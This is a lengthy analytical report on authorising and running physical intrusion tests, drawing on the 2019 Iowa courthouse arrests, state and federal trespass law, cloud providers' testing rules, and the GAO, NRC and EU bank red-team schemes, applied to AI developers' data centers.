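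State senators were angrier than the investigators. On 4 October, Chief Justice Mark Cady apologised to their oversight committee and promised that the mistakes would not happen again (Hanson, 2019, *Iowa chief justice apologizes for courthouse break-ins*). Senator Tony Bisignano called the affair a "covert stupid operation" that had endangered the officers and the testers. Senator Zach Whiting later said that someone could have been injured, shot or killed because nobody had contacted the county or the police in advance.

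Nothing in the body-camera record suggests that the deputies came close to shooting anyone, and the testers praised their conduct. But Whiting's warning was about what the plan could have led to. Officers were circling a dark building after midnight while two strangers with backpacks were inside. Leonard said the backpacks had reminded him of pressure-cooker bombs, though no one asked to look inside them before the arrest. The testers managed the risk well by calling out, keeping their hands in view and asking before they moved, but a plan shouldn't depend on everyone behaving that well.

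### What changed in Iowa

On 10 October 2019, the day the report became public, Cady banned security testers from breaking into courthouses or entering them outside regular business hours. He also ordered that a lawyer review every testing contract and that the state court administrator personally approve each one, with input from sheriffs and building security.

The Iowa Senate's *Senate File 2394* (2020) would have given counties and cities exclusive control of the court buildings they provide and barred judges from hearing disputes over whether the security was adequate. Boshart (2020), in *Iowa Senate acts on courthouse jurisdiction*, reported that the Senate passed the bill by 45 votes to 1 on 11 March 2020. Two days later the House sent it to a committee, where it died.

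The bill would still have let a county agree to a test of its own courthouse, so the ban on testing came from Chief Justice Cady's order. In their 2026 statement, DeMercurio and Wynn complained that Iowa had "enacted restrictions that dramatically limit proactive security testing" and criticised "laws written from fear", without naming any. Cady's order fits the first description, at least for the courts. It rules out the kind of midnight test that found the front door of the Adel courthouse unlatched, which a daytime test would have missed. The parts of the order on legal review and on talking to sheriffs would have prevented most of the trouble without the ban.

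### Lessons for contracts

McAndrew said there was no industry standard for the legal side of such work. He attributed the failure to Coalfire's assumption that a court system controls its courthouses, and said the company "didn't understand the nuances" of what the state owned and what the county owned. Chris Nickerson, who founded a competing firm, blamed Coalfire for poor planning and contract management. He said a testing firm has to teach its clients about these pitfalls, starting with whether the city, the state and the building's owner all agree. Nickerson's argument is stronger, because a testing firm does such jobs all year, while the Judicial Branch had bought two in four years.

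A contract first needs written consent from everyone who controls the building, including when an AI developer rents space in someone else's data center. It also needs a single statement of the permitted hours, in local time, that explicitly says whether nights are included. If the contract allows lockpicks but not forcing a door, it should define force, preferably with an example, because a sheriff may have to interpret it in the middle of the night.

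The contact numbers on the letter were also a problem in Adel, where the testers say only one of the three worked. Somebody should call each number the day before the test, and at least one contact should be awake while it runs and close enough to come in person. The testing firm also needs a lawyer on call. DeMercurio made about thirty calls from the jail in the middle of the night and reached no one at Coalfire because people were asleep.

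Deciding whether to tell the police is harder. McAndrew said that Coalfire would probably insist on it in future, at least for public clients. If the patrols know about a test, it can't measure their response, and word may reach the guards. One compromise is to tell a single senior officer, who can follow the response and call it off. In Adel that officer would have been Leonard, who might well have refused to allow the test. A refusal would have been a good outcome, because he and the Judicial Branch could have argued about ownership by phone in August, and the testers could have spent the week on buildings nobody disputed.

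The rules for a test should also have a separate clause on deliberately setting off alarms, since the Iowa rules forbade disabling alarms, which is different. If the client wants to know whether the alarm reaches the dispatcher, someone from the control group can sit with the dispatcher and cancel the call when it comes in. Timing the deputies' drive adds little and endangers other people on the road.

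### Whether the arrests made testing rarer

Many testers feared that the case would scare people away from the work. Kennedy called it extremely concerning for his own consultants, and security professionals travelled to Adel for the public meeting partly because they saw their trade at risk. The fear is reasonable, because a tester who might go to jail for following a client's instructions will want more money or a different job, and a client who has read about the case may settle for an audit.

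Neither the testers nor their critics give a count of physical tests before and after 2019. A count would be hard to interpret, because the pandemic emptied offices about six months after the arrests and would have reduced testing anyway. The only documented reduction is the one Cady ordered in Iowa's own courts. McAndrew's plans for legal review and notice to the police would make tests slower to arrange, and perhaps more expensive, but he did not say that Coalfire would do fewer.

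However, DeMercurio told Darknet Diaries that in the first year after the arrests, clients who asked for the pair by name brought in more than $5 million of work. He was speaking from memory and has since fallen out with the company, and Wynn followed the claim with "I think". Some of the money probably paid for ordinary hacking tests. At most, his account shows that the arrests were good publicity for one firm, and other firms could still have lost work.

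Security firms still sell physical intrusion tests. NCC Group's *Service Module Physical Testing* (2024), a large firm's standard contract terms, covers both a cooperative review with client staff present and a penetration test, and defines a "Permission Letter". Secureworks' *Physical Security Testing* describes covert engagements that begin with a call to agree on the rules, contacts and acceptance of risk. Neither firm says how many tests it sells, or whether it wrote these terms because of the Iowa arrests. Careful firms had such paperwork long before then, and so did Coalfire.

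DeMercurio and Wynn said in 2020 that they had heard of other testers whom police held until somebody cleared things up, but of none who had faced charges. When the podcast returned to the story in 2026, its host still called them the first testers ever wrongfully arrested for the work. One prosecution among an unknown number of tests isn't enough to calculate how often testers are prosecuted, but if prosecutions were common, the two would probably have heard of others.

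There is little sign that the case made physical testing much rarer outside Iowa's courts, though nobody has measured this properly. DeMercurio, one of the two testers, left Coalfire, struggled to find another testing job because of the case, and took six months off. DeMercurio then helped found Kaiju Security, which sells simulated attacks. Wynn, the other tester, has since joined the company.

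## Who can authorise a test at an AI developer's site

The Iowa testers had a letter signed by the tenant of a building that somebody else owned. AI developers are often tenants too, renting offices in towers that have their own guards and putting servers in data centers that other companies run. Permission from the developer's head of security may therefore cover only part of the route a tester plans to take.

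### What permission changes

A tester who slips into an office at night and opens a locked room does most of what a burglar does, but has permission and doesn't mean to steal anything. *People v. Gauze* (1975), a California case unrelated to security testing, gives a clear explanation of why permission matters. James Gauze quarrelled with his roommate, borrowed a shotgun, came home and shot him. He was convicted of assault and burglary. The state Supreme Court unanimously upheld the assault conviction but reversed the burglary conviction. Writing for the court, Mosk reasoned that burglary invades somebody's right to possess a building, and that only a person with no right to be there can commit it.

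A tenant can invite a tester into the rooms it rents, because the relevant right is possession. But the invitation can be limited to certain purposes. Mosk cited an 1892 ruling that a thief who walks into an open shop planning to steal enters uninvited, and explained that the public is invited in only for lawful purposes. Similarly, a tester's authorisation letter covers only the places and purposes written in it.

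Mosk also quoted an earlier court's view that burglary laws exist mainly to prevent violence, since an intruder may hurt the occupants and frightened occupants may hurt the intruder. Permission doesn't remove the second danger, because a guard who meets a tester may not have seen the authorisation letter.

### One rented hall and four companies

Anthropic uses both its own data centers and colocation, according to its job advertisement *Lead, Data Center Security Operations (North America)*. Applicants need to understand how the relationship between operator and tenant changes a site's controls, vendors and incident response. A second advertisement, *Lead, Data Center Security Delivery (Construction to Operations)*, describes Anthropic building several campuses at once and handing each one to an operating partner. Another company may therefore control entry even to a campus that Anthropic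 builds.

Suppose a developer rents one hall in a data center. One company owns the land and building, a second runs them, and a third supplies the guards. The developer wants a tester to come through the gate at night, enter the hall and leave a sticker on one of its racks.

| Part of the site | Whose written permission covers it | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Gate, fence and car park | The owner, or the operator if the owner has given it control of the grounds | The tester may be trespassing before reaching anything the developer rents |
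| Lobby, corridors and hall door | The operator | The operator has to treat the entry as a real intrusion |
| The developer's racks | The developer | A tester working for the owner or operator has to stop at the rack door |
| Other customers' racks | Each of those customers | Nobody else can agree for them, so the route has to avoid their racks |
| The guards | The guard company, usually through its contract with the operator | The entry may still be lawful, but the company hasn't agreed to let anyone deceive its staff |

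The details depend on the contracts. If the owner has leased the whole site to the operator, the operator can probably authorise a test of the gate as well, but the testing firm should read that lease or get the owner's signature too. A developer that rents its space can normally bring visitors through the lobby if they sign in and show identification. A tester using a false name breaks that condition, so the developer can't treat the tester as an ordinary guest.

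A missing signature from the data center operator would probably cause the most trouble. The building also houses other customers' machines, so if the operator finds a stranger inside, it may have to lock down the site, call the police and warn those customers. It could also end the developer's lease. The guard company's agreement matters because, if a guard or tester gets hurt, the company's insurer may argue that nobody told it about this kind of risk.

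The developer can get all these signatures long before a test, so that collecting them doesn't warn everybody. When it signs the lease, it can ask for a clause that allows unannounced tests throughout the year under agreed conditions, and for a matching clause in the operator's contract with the guard company. After that, only one manager at each company needs to know the date.

The general contractor usually controls the gate of a building site until the handover, so it signs the authorisation instead of the operator. The handover is also a good time to ask the operator for a testing clause, because an operator that wants a site to go live is easier to persuade than one already collecting rent. In its advertisement for a delivery lead, Anthropic asks for experience holding operators, landlords and vendors to their security obligations "with evidence rather than assurances", and gives the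 lead the power to withhold sign-off. The advertisement does not mention intrusion tests, but the result of one would be evidence of that kind.

If an operator still refuses, the developer can ask it to commission its own test and share the report. Or the developer can test only the hall it rents, starting with a tester whom the operator has let in as a normal visitor. This smaller test leaves out the gate and lobby, but it shows whether an ordinary visitor can reach the racks without an escort.

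### California offices

California's burglary statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 468* (2025), defines a burglar as someone who enters a building intending to steal or to commit any felony. The California Senate's committee summary, also titled *AB 468*, adds that the offence covers commercial buildings and is second degree unless the building is an inhabited dwelling. An honest tester doesn't intend to steal or commit a felony, but police who find a stranger with lockpicks at night can't know that, and the authorisation letter is the best evidence the tester can offer.

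Trespass is the more likely charge if the paperwork is wrong. California's trespass section, reproduced in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 602* (2023), makes it a misdemeanour to enter and occupy a building without the consent of the owner, the owner's agent or whoever lawfully possesses it. Any one of them can consent, so a developer can sign for the floors it rents. The landlord usually keeps possession of the lobby, lifts and car park, so a tester who wants to start there needs the landlord's signature.

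It is also an offence to refuse to leave private premises when the owner, an agent or the person in possession asks. A guard who works for the landlord may well count as an agent. A tester who keeps bluffing after that guard orders them out may commit an offence in the lobby, even with a valid letter of authorisation from the tenant upstairs. The rules of engagement can deal with this by requiring testers to leave or show the letter once anybody in charge clearly tells them to go.

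Landlords can also ask the police in advance to remove trespassers. Under the 2023 law, an owner who is away can file a single request covering up to 12 months, up from 30 days, and a similar request can cover premises that are closed to the public and posted as closed. A San Diego County Sheriff's Department form authorises deputies to enforce the trespass laws in the owner's absence and asks them to tell people without a right to be there to leave or face arrest. An officer who answers an alarm at a building covered by a request already has the owner's request, so the testing firm should ask the landlord whether one is on file. The landlord can withdraw it in writing for the week of the test.

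A tester who records phone calls in California may also need the consent of everyone on the line. *Penal Code section 632* makes it a crime to record a confidential conversation without that consent, punishable by a fine of up to $2,500 per violation, jail or both. On mobile and cordless phones, everyone has to consent even if the conversation isn't confidential, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2021). The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that this rule applies to people on the call as well as eavesdroppers (Akin Gump, *California Supreme Court Increases Privacy Protections for Covered Cellular Communications*).

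Calling from another state doesn't reliably avoid the rule. Texas requires only one party's consent, but in 2006 California's Supreme Court applied California law to a brokerage that recorded calls in Georgia with its California clients. The developer's consent to the test isn't enough either, because the person on the phone also has to agree. The simplest solution is to take notes instead of recording. Testers who wear hidden cameras into an office should turn off the sound for the same reason. If a help desk already announces to both sides that it records calls, it can supply its own recording.

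### Texas data centers

Under the Texas Legislature's *Burglary and Criminal Trespass*, a person trespasses by entering another's property without effective consent after notice that entry is forbidden. A fence or a sign is enough notice, so practically every data center meets that condition. The state's penal code counts a person in possession as an owner, so a tenant can consent to entry to its own hall. Consent obtained by fraud is not effective, so a guard who lets a tester in because of a false work order has not given valid consent. The tester therefore depends entirely on the signatures in the authorisation letter.

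Trespass is normally a Class B misdemeanour, with up to 180 days in jail. It becomes Class A, with up to a year, in a "critical infrastructure facility" completely enclosed by a fence or other barrier. As of 2024 the list included refineries, power plants, substations and the central switching offices of telephone companies, but not data centers. A prosecutor might argue that a data center resembles a switching office, but that argument looks weak because courts generally read criminal statutes narrowly.

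Parts of a large AI data center may still be on the list, because many sites have a substation inside the fence and some have a gas power plant. A tester who enters the substation risks the higher charge, rather than the lower one for crossing the field to the server hall. The rules of engagement should put the power equipment out of bounds for this reason and because high voltage can kill. Carrying a deadly weapon also raises the offence to Class A, so testers should keep knives out of their tool bags.

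In 2019 Texas created a separate Class A offence of entering a facility without the owner's consent, intending to interrupt its operation, set out in the Texas Legislature's *Intent to Impair or Interrupt Operation of Critical Infrastructure Facility*. A tester under orders not to touch running machines has no such intent. According to the Texas Legislature's *Protection of Critical Infrastructure Facilities*, the same chapter protects listed facilities that are still under construction, so a half-built power plant on an AI campus can count. The chapter's list of facilities is separate from the trespass list, and legislators have amended it, so the testing firm's lawyer should check whether the current version names data centers.

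Texas also offers testers a defence that would have suited the pair in Iowa. It protects people doing their job for an entity that had consent to enter, or that they reasonably believed had consent. A signed letter and a contract would be strong evidence of reasonable belief, even if the signer lacked authority over the building. But the defence only helps once a case reaches prosecutors and courts, so a deputy can still arrest testers at the site.

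### Federal law and a British comparison

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a federal crime to access a computer without authorization. It covers a physical tester who plugs a device into a server, logs in with a stolen password or, arguably, presents a copied badge to a door system. The owner of the computer has to give permission. In the rented hall, the servers may belong to the developer, but the computers that control the doors probably belong to the operator, so a badge test there needs the operator's consent for both the building and the door system.

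In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under this law for good-faith security research. The department defines such research as work done solely to find or fix security flaws, in a way designed to avoid harm, with the results used mainly to make systems safer. A tester with a proper contract hardly needs the policy, since the access is authorised, but it may help if the contract has a gap. The policy doesn't apply to burglary or trespass, and it doesn't stop a company from suing. It also doesn't bind state prosecutors, who brought all the charges in Iowa.

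A developer that leases land from the US Department of Energy can authorise tests of its own building, but only the department can authorise a tester to cross the rest of the site. In July 2025 the department chose four sites for AI data centers: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River. Entering department property without authorisation is a federal offence where the required warning notice is posted, and the penalty can be a year in prison if the property is fenced or walled. Armed guards protect nuclear material on parts of some of these sites, so the lease should state who patrols the developer's plot and who responds to its alarms.

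In England and Wales, a tester faces greater legal risk from accessing a computer without authorisation than from entering an office without permission. Unauthorised entry is usually a civil matter, and burglary requires entry as a trespasser with an intent to steal, do serious injury or cause damage. In September 2024 the British government classed data centres as critical national infrastructure, but that did not create a new trespass offence. The Computer Misuse Act had no defence for good-faith research when Parliament passed it in 1990, and security researchers have campaigned for one for years. A British test therefore needs particularly careful consent for any device the tester plugs in.

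### Who a tester may pretend to be

A developer can authorise testers to lie to its staff, but not to pose as public officials, because the laws against impersonating officials protect the public's trust in real ones. Posing as a federal officer and acting in that role carries up to three years in prison. In Texas, it is a felony to pose as a public servant in order to make someone submit to that authority. California has its own offences for posing as a police officer or firefighter.

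This rules out posing as a fire inspector, one of the best pretexts for entering a data center. Guards know they can't just turn an inspector away, and an inspector has a reason to see every room. A developer worried about this pretext can ask the local fire department to send a real inspector without warning the guards, and see whether anybody checks the inspector's credentials or calls the department to confirm the visit.

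A tester who poses as working for a real company also needs that company's consent. If the tester claims to be an engineer from the firm that maintains the cooling, and the guard correctly rings the firm to check, the firm will say it sent nobody and may then report a fraud to the police. Using an invented company avoids this but makes the test weaker, because the guard has never heard of it. It is better to get written permission from the real firm and make sure that whoever answers its phone during the test can reach the control group.

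Tests also affect employees' privacy, because testers see family photographs on desks, private messages on open screens and what staff have posted about themselves online. California's consumer privacy law has covered employees' data since 2023, and the testing firm's notes about named people may fall under it. The contract can put bags, personal phones and homes off limits, and set a date for deleting photographs that show staff. Microsoft's security testing rules require a tester who accidentally comes across data they have no right to access to stop at once, report it and delete it.

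### What Amazon, Microsoft and Google allow

A developer that trains its models in somebody else's cloud has even less control over the building than a colocation tenant, and may not know which hall its machines are in. The three largest American providers let customers run test attacks on their own cloud accounts, but not on people or buildings.

AWS's *Vulnerability Reporting*, which covers Amazon's cloud business, excludes physical attacks on employees, offices and data centers, and social engineering of employees, contractors, vendors or service providers. Anyone who attempts these permanently loses access to the company's programme for reporting flaws. Google's *Cloud Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* includes the request "please do not try to sneak into Google offices". Microsoft bans phishing and social engineering of its employees. Its rules don't explicitly mention buildings, but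 they forbid access to data or property without the owner's written consent, and give the extraction of model weights as an example of what testers may not do.

| Provider | Tests of the customer's own cloud resources | Tests of the provider's people and sites |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon (AWS) | No approval needed for listed services; a request form for red-team exercises and simulated phishing | Excluded, including offices and data centers |
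| Microsoft | Microsoft has needed no advance approval since June 2017, but its rules still apply | Phishing and social engineering of staff forbidden; buildings not named |
| Google | No notice needed if the test affects only the customer's projects | Entering offices and phishing staff forbidden; data centers not named |

For tests of a customer's own resources, AWS's request form asks for a full description of any simulated phishing campaign or red-team exercise, including the risks. Google's *Cloud Security FAQ* requires customers to follow the company's terms of service and acceptable use policy and to keep their tests within their own projects.

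A red team can break Microsoft's rules even when it tests only its own client, because Microsoft forbids using its services to phish other people and the ban, as written, makes no exception for a client that has agreed. A testing firm that sends its fake emails from Microsoft's cloud should get clearance from Microsoft first. Microsoft also reserves the right to interrupt an attack in progress, even if it is part of a valid test, so a campaign may stop halfway and leave the client with a misleadingly low failure rate.

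The providers have good reasons for these restrictions. A cloud company has too many customers to let each one send testers to its sites, and AWS points out that a customer can give permission only for its own accounts. AWS also says it can't authorise research on anyone else's infrastructure, and Google takes the same position on services that its vendors run. So even a provider willing to allow a test might need its landlord's permission.

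These public rules apply to outside researchers and ordinary customers. A very large customer could still negotiate a joint exercise in its own contract, and an AI developer that spends billions with one provider has some bargaining power. Amazon requires its own suppliers to carry out penetration tests, including social engineering, at least once a year and to hand over the results on request. An AI developer could ask its cloud provider for the same, perhaps with physical entry added. Without such a clause, it has to rely on the provider's audits for the building that holds its model weights.

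### Whether to tell the police

Even if every company on the site consents to a test, the police may not know about it when they respond to an alarm. Telling them beforehand reduces the dangers that the Iowa sheriff and senators complained about. Those dangers may have grown for AI companies, because guards who remember the April 2026 firebomb attack on OpenAI may be quicker to use force.

The argument for not telling the police about a test is that the guards may find out. Some private guards are retired police officers, and in parts of the United States serving officers work guard shifts when they are off duty. A guard who hears that testers are coming will check badges they would otherwise let through, and the client will pay for a result that makes its security look better than it is.

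These aims conflict less than they seem to, because most clients are testing their guards, not the police. The client loses very little if one senior police officer knows about the test and doesn't tell the guards. There is therefore a strong case for telling an officer before a night test at a fenced data center. A tester who tailgates into an office at eleven in the morning is much less likely to meet the police, so a good letter naming a contact who answers the phone may be enough.

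A sealed notice is one way to keep the test secret. The client's lawyer gives a senior police officer an envelope with the address, the dates and photographs of the testers, and the officer opens it only if a call comes in from that address. Because the officer may be asleep, a note on the address can be added to the dispatcher's system, asking whoever takes the call to ring the officer without explaining why.

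Keeping a contact available all night takes, in practice, two people working shifts. At a rented data hall, both the operator and the developer need to provide a contact, because a guard has no reason to obey a tenant. A careful guard won't trust the phone number on the testers' authorisation letter, since an intruder can forge a letter and have an accomplice answer the phone. The site's control room should keep the contacts' numbers on file, and the guard should call those.

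Some tests use an agreed stop word, which a tester says when things are getting dangerous. It works only if the guards know it, so the guard company has to teach it as a standing procedure, not in the week before a test. Real intruders may then learn it too, so the word should only make everyone stand still while the control room checks, and should never get anyone released.

In an indemnity, the client promises to pay the testers' legal costs, bail and lost earnings if the police arrest them for work done within the agreed rules. The data center operator will probably want the developer to indemnify it in case a test cuts off other customers. Many insurance policies exclude deliberate or criminal acts, and an insurer may treat an authorised break-in as both. The testing firm should ask its insurer to confirm in writing that the policy covers this work, including an arrest that later proves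 unjustified.

None of this money can make a prosecutor drop a charge or remove an arrest from a tester's record, so the signatures are still needed.

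## Where such tests are already routine: federal buildings, nuclear plants and banks

An AI developer has to get permission for these tests by contract, from each party separately. In some other fields, public bodies have ordered or run such tests for years. The best-documented examples are US federal buildings, US nuclear plants and European banks.

### Federal buildings

The Federal Protective Service, part of the Department of Homeland Security, uses about 13,000 contract guards to check visitors at federal buildings. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, sometimes sends investigators to try to get past them.

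In April and May 2009, GAO investigators carried the parts of a homemade bomb into ten high-security buildings in four cities, and nobody stopped them. They had weakened the explosive so that it could not go off. Goldstein (2009), in *Homeland Security*, told a Senate committee that they showed driving licences, walked through the metal detectors and put their briefcases through the X-ray machines. At three buildings they noticed that the guard wasn't looking at the screen. At one, a guard asked about an item and then let it through. The investigators assembled the device in a restroom, asking employees to let them in if it was locked, and walked around several floors with it.

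GAO chose the ten buildings by judgement, so its result of ten entries in ten attempts applies only to those buildings. If it had picked them at random, the result would mean that at least 74% of such attempts succeed, by the same arithmetic as for a run of failures. Only eight of the attempts tested guards, because two of the buildings, both leased, had no guards at the entrance when the investigators arrived. The lack of guards there is hard to reconcile with Goldstein's description of screening at all ten, unless the screening machines were running unattended.

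The same testimony gives likely reasons for the failures. In one region, 1,500 guards had gone without their required X-ray training since 2004. Of 663 guards whose records GAO checked, 411 had at least one expired certificate. Supervisors seldom inspected guards at night, and during one of the few night inspections they found an armed guard asleep after taking a prescription painkiller. A client told only that the testers got in might replace the guards without fixing the gaps in training.

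The Federal Protective Service had run a few intrusion tests of its own. In one, in 2008, its agents brought a fake bomb in a box into a building through a loading area and then lost track of the box. A guard took it to the mail room, opened it and panicked. Officials in that region then cancelled the testing programme. A tester who plants a dummy device at an AI developer should keep it in sight or put a label inside with a phone number that somebody answers.

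In 2024, GAO's investigators used less alarming objects, carried in a bag: a baton, pepper spray, or a multi-purpose tool with a knife. According to GAO's *Federal Protective Service* (2025), guards at 14 buildings found the item in 14 of 27 attempts. With so few attempts, the guards' true detection rate could be from about 32% to 71%. However, guards also missed about half of the items in the Federal Protective Service's own covert tests, based on 488 usable records from fiscal years 2020 to 2023. In earlier agency tests that GAO reported in 2010, guards detected 18 items in 53 tests. The improvement from a third to a half may be real, but the agency only began using a standard test kit in all regions in 2022, so the older tests may have been harder or easier.

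Guards also found more than 750,000 prohibited items in those four fiscal years, but the covert tests are needed to estimate how many they missed.

The agency learned little from its hundreds of tests. Its staff gave "human factor" as the reason for failure in more than 80% of the cases GAO reviewed, even where their notes described faulty equipment or a guard who skipped a second search. They recorded similar outcomes as a pass in one place and a fail in another. Some guards who missed a mock bomb got extra training in screening sensitive areas of the body. In May 2026, GAO still listed all its recommendations on the subject as open. Government Executive (2025) reports that the House of Representatives voted 402 to 0 that year for a bill that would require the agency to standardise its analysis of covert tests and guard companies to retrain anyone who failed.

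In 2025 GAO tested medical facilities run by the Department of Veterans Affairs, which mostly have open doors. GAO's *Facility Security* (2026) reports that investigators carried a knife longer than federal law allows into 30 facilities, and staff detected it at none of them. That result was predictable at the 28 facilities that had no metal detectors. Managers at two of the medical centers GAO visited worried that detectors would slow people down or make the place unwelcoming. At one of the two facilities with a detector, it was not in use. At the other it sounded, but nobody questioned the investigator.

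Another part of the same exercise was closer to an office intrusion test. The investigators tried to enter areas closed to the public at 16 facilities and succeeded at eight, reaching staff offices, storage rooms and a laboratory for drawing blood. Locked doors kept them out at five. At two, staff stopped and questioned them after they had entered. The investigators improvised these attempts when they saw an opportunity, so the counts are rough, but locks seem to have stopped them more often than staff did. At Twente, by contrast, students sometimes got a locked room opened by asking a caretaker.

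### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American commercial reactors, has staged mock attacks on them since 1991. Each plant faced one about every eight years before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and one every three years afterwards. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 made the three-year interval mandatory, and the mock attackers come from outside the plant, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*. Section 170D of the Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to report the results to Congress every year.

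Each plant must be able to defeat a "design basis threat", a description of the attackers' equipment and tactics that the NRC sets and revises. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* for 2025 describes an inspection in two phases. First, inspectors walk the site, count the defenders and their positions, and play out attacks on a model of the plant. They then write attack scenarios aimed at the weak points they found, with help from active-duty members of the US Special Operations Command.

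In the second phase, a trained mock adversary force tries to reach the safety equipment and simulate destroying enough of it to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel pool. Only the attackers and the inspection team know the target (NRC, 2013). The plant keeps its normal guards on duty in case of a real attack, while a second guard force defends against the mock one. Electronic equipment simulates the weapons and explosives. The NRC tells the FBI about the exercise, and some local officials watch or take part, according to the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants*.

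Nuclear plants know that a mock attack is coming because they have to put a second guard force in place for it. The exercise therefore tests whether the defence plan works when everybody is alert, while GAO's visits test what guards do on a normal day. This difference and the much better training of nuclear guards may explain much of the gap in results. In 2025 the NRC ran 33 exercises in 18 inspections. The defenders succeeded in 30, and the NRC rated one exercise marginal and two ineffective. Three more were cancelled because of weather and a lapse in government funding.

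The NRC counted eight ineffective exercises from 2018 to 2025, never more than two in a year. It rated the resulting findings in all eight as having very low security significance, its lowest grade. Either the plants' failures mattered little, or the grading scale understates how serious it is to lose a mock battle. Outsiders can't tell which, because the NRC publishes yearly totals and keeps the details in a non-public annex. It also doesn't disclose the schedule or the sites in advance.

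The closest parallel to protecting model weights is at two fuel facilities, in Virginia and Tennessee, that handle highly enriched uranium. They have to defend against both theft and sabotage, so mock attackers may try to take material as well as wreck equipment. An AI data center faces the same two threats, although a thief there might not need to carry anything out.

On 3 April 2026 the NRC's commissioners voted that the agency would stop running the exercises itself after 2028. Plant operators will then conduct them, and the NRC will observe one at each inspection and drop labels such as "effective" and "ineffective". Jeremy Groom, an NRC official quoted in Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), argued that operators know their plants best and that both sides learn more when the exercises aren't scored. He said the NRC would still choose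 the target. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) adds that the agency will still review and approve the scenarios and that the new security inspections will use about half the resources.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of the nuclear industry, objected in *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) that the vote would phase out independent inspections that Congress had required. Groom may be right that people learn more without a score, but the loss of independence is harder to defend. An operator that plans its own test has a reason to plan one it can pass. Information about a test can also reach the people taking it, as happened at a weapons plant in Tennessee.

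### How guards at Y-12 learned about their tests

The Y-12 complex in Oak Ridge stores enriched uranium and dismantles nuclear weapons for the Department of Energy (DOE). On 26 June 2003 its guards faced four simulated attacks. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) reports that the test was meant to supply realistic data for the site's security plan, but that two guards had been allowed to see computer simulations of all four attacks shortly beforehand.

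Computer models had predicted that the guards would decisively lose at least two of the mock attacks, according to The Vindicator's *Probe finds guards cheated in nuke plant terrorism drills*. The guards evidently did better, which made the site manager suspicious enough to investigate. An executive of Wackenhut, the guard company, replied that nothing wrong had occurred and that nobody would have complained if the guards had lost. Guards also told inspectors about drills in earlier years. *Cheating on Security Tests at Y-12 Is Nothing New*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), quotes the inspectors' list of what guards had learned in advance: the building and wall the attackers would choose, their target, and whether they would use a diversion.

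Early on 28 July 2012, three anti-nuclear protesters cut through the perimeter fences at Y-12 and reached the building that holds the country's bomb-grade uranium, where they left spray paint and blood on the walls. A month later, the Department of Energy sent inspectors to examine the whole guard force. The inspection included a written knowledge test, and someone gave the questions and answers in advance to captains, lieutenants and officers who were due to take it, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012).

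The inspector general, Gregory Friedman, did not believe the explanation that those involved had not paid attention to what they were handling. The department had to postpone and rewrite the test. The same guard company, by then called WSI Oak Ridge, lost its contract to supply more than 500 guards at Y-12, though it said its employees had meant no harm, according to Oak Ridge Today's *DOE inspector finds no evidence of cheating but questions testimony* (2012).

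The protesters broke in nine years after the 2003 test, so the break-in can't simply be blamed on the compromised tests. But the 2003 results were supposed to inform the site's security plan, so a false pass could have done lasting harm by keeping planners from learning where to add guards.

### Red-team tests of European banks

The European Central Bank (ECB) published TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-based Ethical Red Teaming), a common method for testing banks with red teams, in May 2018. In December 2022, the EU adopted the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a law on how financial firms should withstand IT failures and attacks. It requires the firms that their supervisors select to undergo a "threat-led penetration test" at least every three years. The ECB updated TIBER-EU in early 2025 to match DORA, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190*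 (2025) sets out how firms are selected and how each phase of a test runs.

A test begins with a threat-intelligence company studying who would want to attack this particular bank and how. The red team turns that research into attack scenarios and a written plan, which it shares with a small control group at the bank and with test managers at the supervising authority. The bank's own defenders don't know about the test. The red team then spends at least twelve weeks attacking the systems the bank uses to serve its customers, whereas the Iowa testers had less than a week for five sites.

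The bank chooses and pays the testers, but DORA limits the choice. Testers need proven expertise, insurance against misconduct and negligence, and either certification or a formal code of conduct. The largest banks may use only outside testers. Smaller ones may use their own staff if the supervisor approves, but must use outside testers for at least every third test. The supervisor must also approve each test's scope. The ECB supervises the largest banks, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB issues TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide*, and national authorities supervise most of the others.

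The tests include social engineering because they copy the methods of real attackers, who often start with a phishing email. Physical entry is optional. TIBER-EU has left each country to decide whether red teams may, for example, plant a device inside a bank. DORA was written to deal with IT risk, which is probably why it doesn't require physical entry. An AI developer that copied the bank rules could therefore leave its offices and data centers untested against physical intrusion.

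The supervisor receives a summary of the findings and the bank's plan for fixing them. The public gets no yearly tally like the NRC's, so outsiders can't judge how often the red teams succeed.

### What would carry over to an AI developer

| Scheme | How often | Who plays the attacker | Do the defenders know? | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO tests of federal buildings | No fixed interval | GAO's own investigators | No | Counts and a description, without the addresses |
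| NRC mock attacks, until 2028 | Every three years | A trained force from outside the plant | Yes, but not the target | Yearly totals |
| EU bank tests | At least every three years | A red team that the bank hires | No, apart from a control group | The method, but not the results |

All three schemes rest on public authority, use trained attackers and test more than once. In each, someone outside the tested organisation also knows what the attackers did. A private developer can copy some of this by contract.

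Public authority gives testers permission to be on site, which a developer has to arrange with its landlord, operator and guard company. It also stops the tested organisation from abandoning the tests after an embarrassing result, which is what the Federal Protective Service region did after the fake bomb. A developer's board could commit to a testing schedule in advance, or accept one in a contract with an insurer or a large customer. Either is weaker than a law, because the board can change its mind and the contract will expire.

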